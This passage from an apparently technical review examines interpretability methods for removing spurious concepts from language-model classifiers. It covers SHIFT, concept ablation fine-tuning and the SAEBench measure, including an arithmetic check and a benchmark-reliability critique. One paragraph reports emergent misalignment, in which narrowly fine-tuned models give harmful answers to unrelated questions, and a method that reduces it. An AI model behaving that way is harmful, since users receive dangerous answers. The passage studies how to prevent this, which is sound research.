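| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

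The concept bottleneck is a rival method that classifies a biography only by its similarity to a set of named concepts. The methods in the last three rows use balanced data that wasn't available to SHIFT, so their results indicate what someone could achieve with better information.

Because the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also give the average accuracy on familiar combinations (male professors and female nurses) and on unfamiliar ones. If $P$ is the profession score and $G$ the gender score, these averages are $P+G-50$ and $P-G+50$. SHIFT lowered accuracy on familiar combinations from 99.3% to 92.5% and raised it on unfamiliar ones from 24.5% to 84.5%. Further training raised the two figures to 95.1% and 91.1%. This training mostly repaired damage from the deletion, although it could have restored the shortcut because it used biographies in which gender predicts the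 label perfectly.

The same arithmetic shows an error in the row for the 55 features chosen with balanced data. The row gives a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% and an average of 84.2% on unfamiliar combinations. If one of the two unfamiliar groups scored 62.9%, the other would have to score above 100%. The same problem arises if the worst group is a familiar one. SHIFT matched this baseline on average accuracy, but its apparent lead in the worst group shouldn't count.

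Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works without anyone knowing the shortcut in advance. The procedure doesn't require that knowledge, since a person only has to judge whether a feature is relevant to profession. But the people who judged the features had built the data and knew that gender was the shortcut. A fairer test would have the 67 features judged by people who know only the task.

The choice of data was much better than in many image experiments. The researchers used the biased training biographies to find the features and unrelated text to interpret them, so SHIFT itself did not use the balanced test set.

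Deleting 55 neurons was much less effective than deleting the autoencoder's features, even though the researchers chose the neurons using gender labels on balanced data. The method therefore worked partly because features were a better unit to delete. Choosing features by judging their relevance worked as well on average as choosing them by measuring their effect on gender predictions.

A good sham is hard to design here. Deleting random features from the whole dictionary would probably be too weak a control, like random directions in an image classifier. Deleting a random 55 of the 67 features would overlap too much with SHIFT, since on average about 45 of them would be features that SHIFT also deletes. It might be better to delete features one at a time in random order and compare the resulting curve with one for the features people rejected.

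The test is also small, with one model, two professions and a shortcut that leaves obvious traces in the text, such as pronouns. The autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can inspect or delete a shortcut in the part they missed.

### Removing concepts during training

SHIFT deletes features after a classifier has learned to use them. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) remove unwanted concepts while a language model is being fine-tuned. They project the chosen directions out of the model's activations, so the model has to learn the new task without them.

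One of their three tasks concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They report about a tenfold reduction in such answers without worse performance on the training task. The questions are unlike the fine-tuning data, so the result tests the model's behaviour outside that data. The method doesn't use examples from the new setting to choose the directions, but somebody still has to recognise which concepts are undesirable, which is easier for researchers who have already seen how the model misbehaves.

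### From a correction to a benchmark

SHIFT is slow to repeat because a person has to read the features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model. Scores with and without the language model's filtering had a correlation of 0.81, high enough to consider skipping the filtering.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the idea into an automatic measure called spurious correlation removal. They train a biased classifier on data in which, for example, profession and gender coincide. They then use gender labels to find the $k$ features most associated with gender, set these to zero, and compute

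$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where the three accuracies belong to the classifier after deletion, the biased classifier, and one trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a full repair. By this formula, SHIFT's accuracy on the biographies would score $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)=0.86$ before further training.

SAEBench uses a formula similar to the one in SHIFT's original evaluation, but it tests the autoencoder rather than the classifier. In SHIFT, a person had to notice irrelevant features without labels for the shortcut, whereas SAEBench uses labels that identify the shortcut from the start. A high SAEBench score means that the autoencoder stores gender in a few features that someone can delete without losing information about profession. It is not evidence that anyone would have found those features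 without the labels.

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 autoencoders, mostly with $k=20$. In Gemma-2-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn coarse and fine features in nested dictionaries, scored best. Most other designs scored worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The researchers suspect that a larger dictionary splits a broad concept into many narrow ones. If so, someone using SHIFT with a larger autoencoder would have more features to find and reject. Matryoshka autoencoders showed no such advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M.

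*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined whether these scores measure quality. Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, first evaluated the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With ten deleted features, the score averaged 0.174, and two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by at least 0.031 for a single evaluation of each to distinguish them reliably. With 500 deleted features, the required difference was 0.086.

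Averaging could reduce the noise, but the score also moved in the wrong direction. Chanin followed four autoencoders through training. With 500 features deleted, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With ten deleted, it fell for two of the four. Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that he could calculate each autoencoder's true quality. When the measure deleted many features, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores.

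Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the measure to evaluate autoencoders. SHIFT's result on the biographies doesn't depend on the measure, because that result is a classifier's accuracy on balanced data. But an engineer applying SHIFT to a larger model must first choose an autoencoder, and the benchmark derived from SHIFT is not a reliable way to do that.
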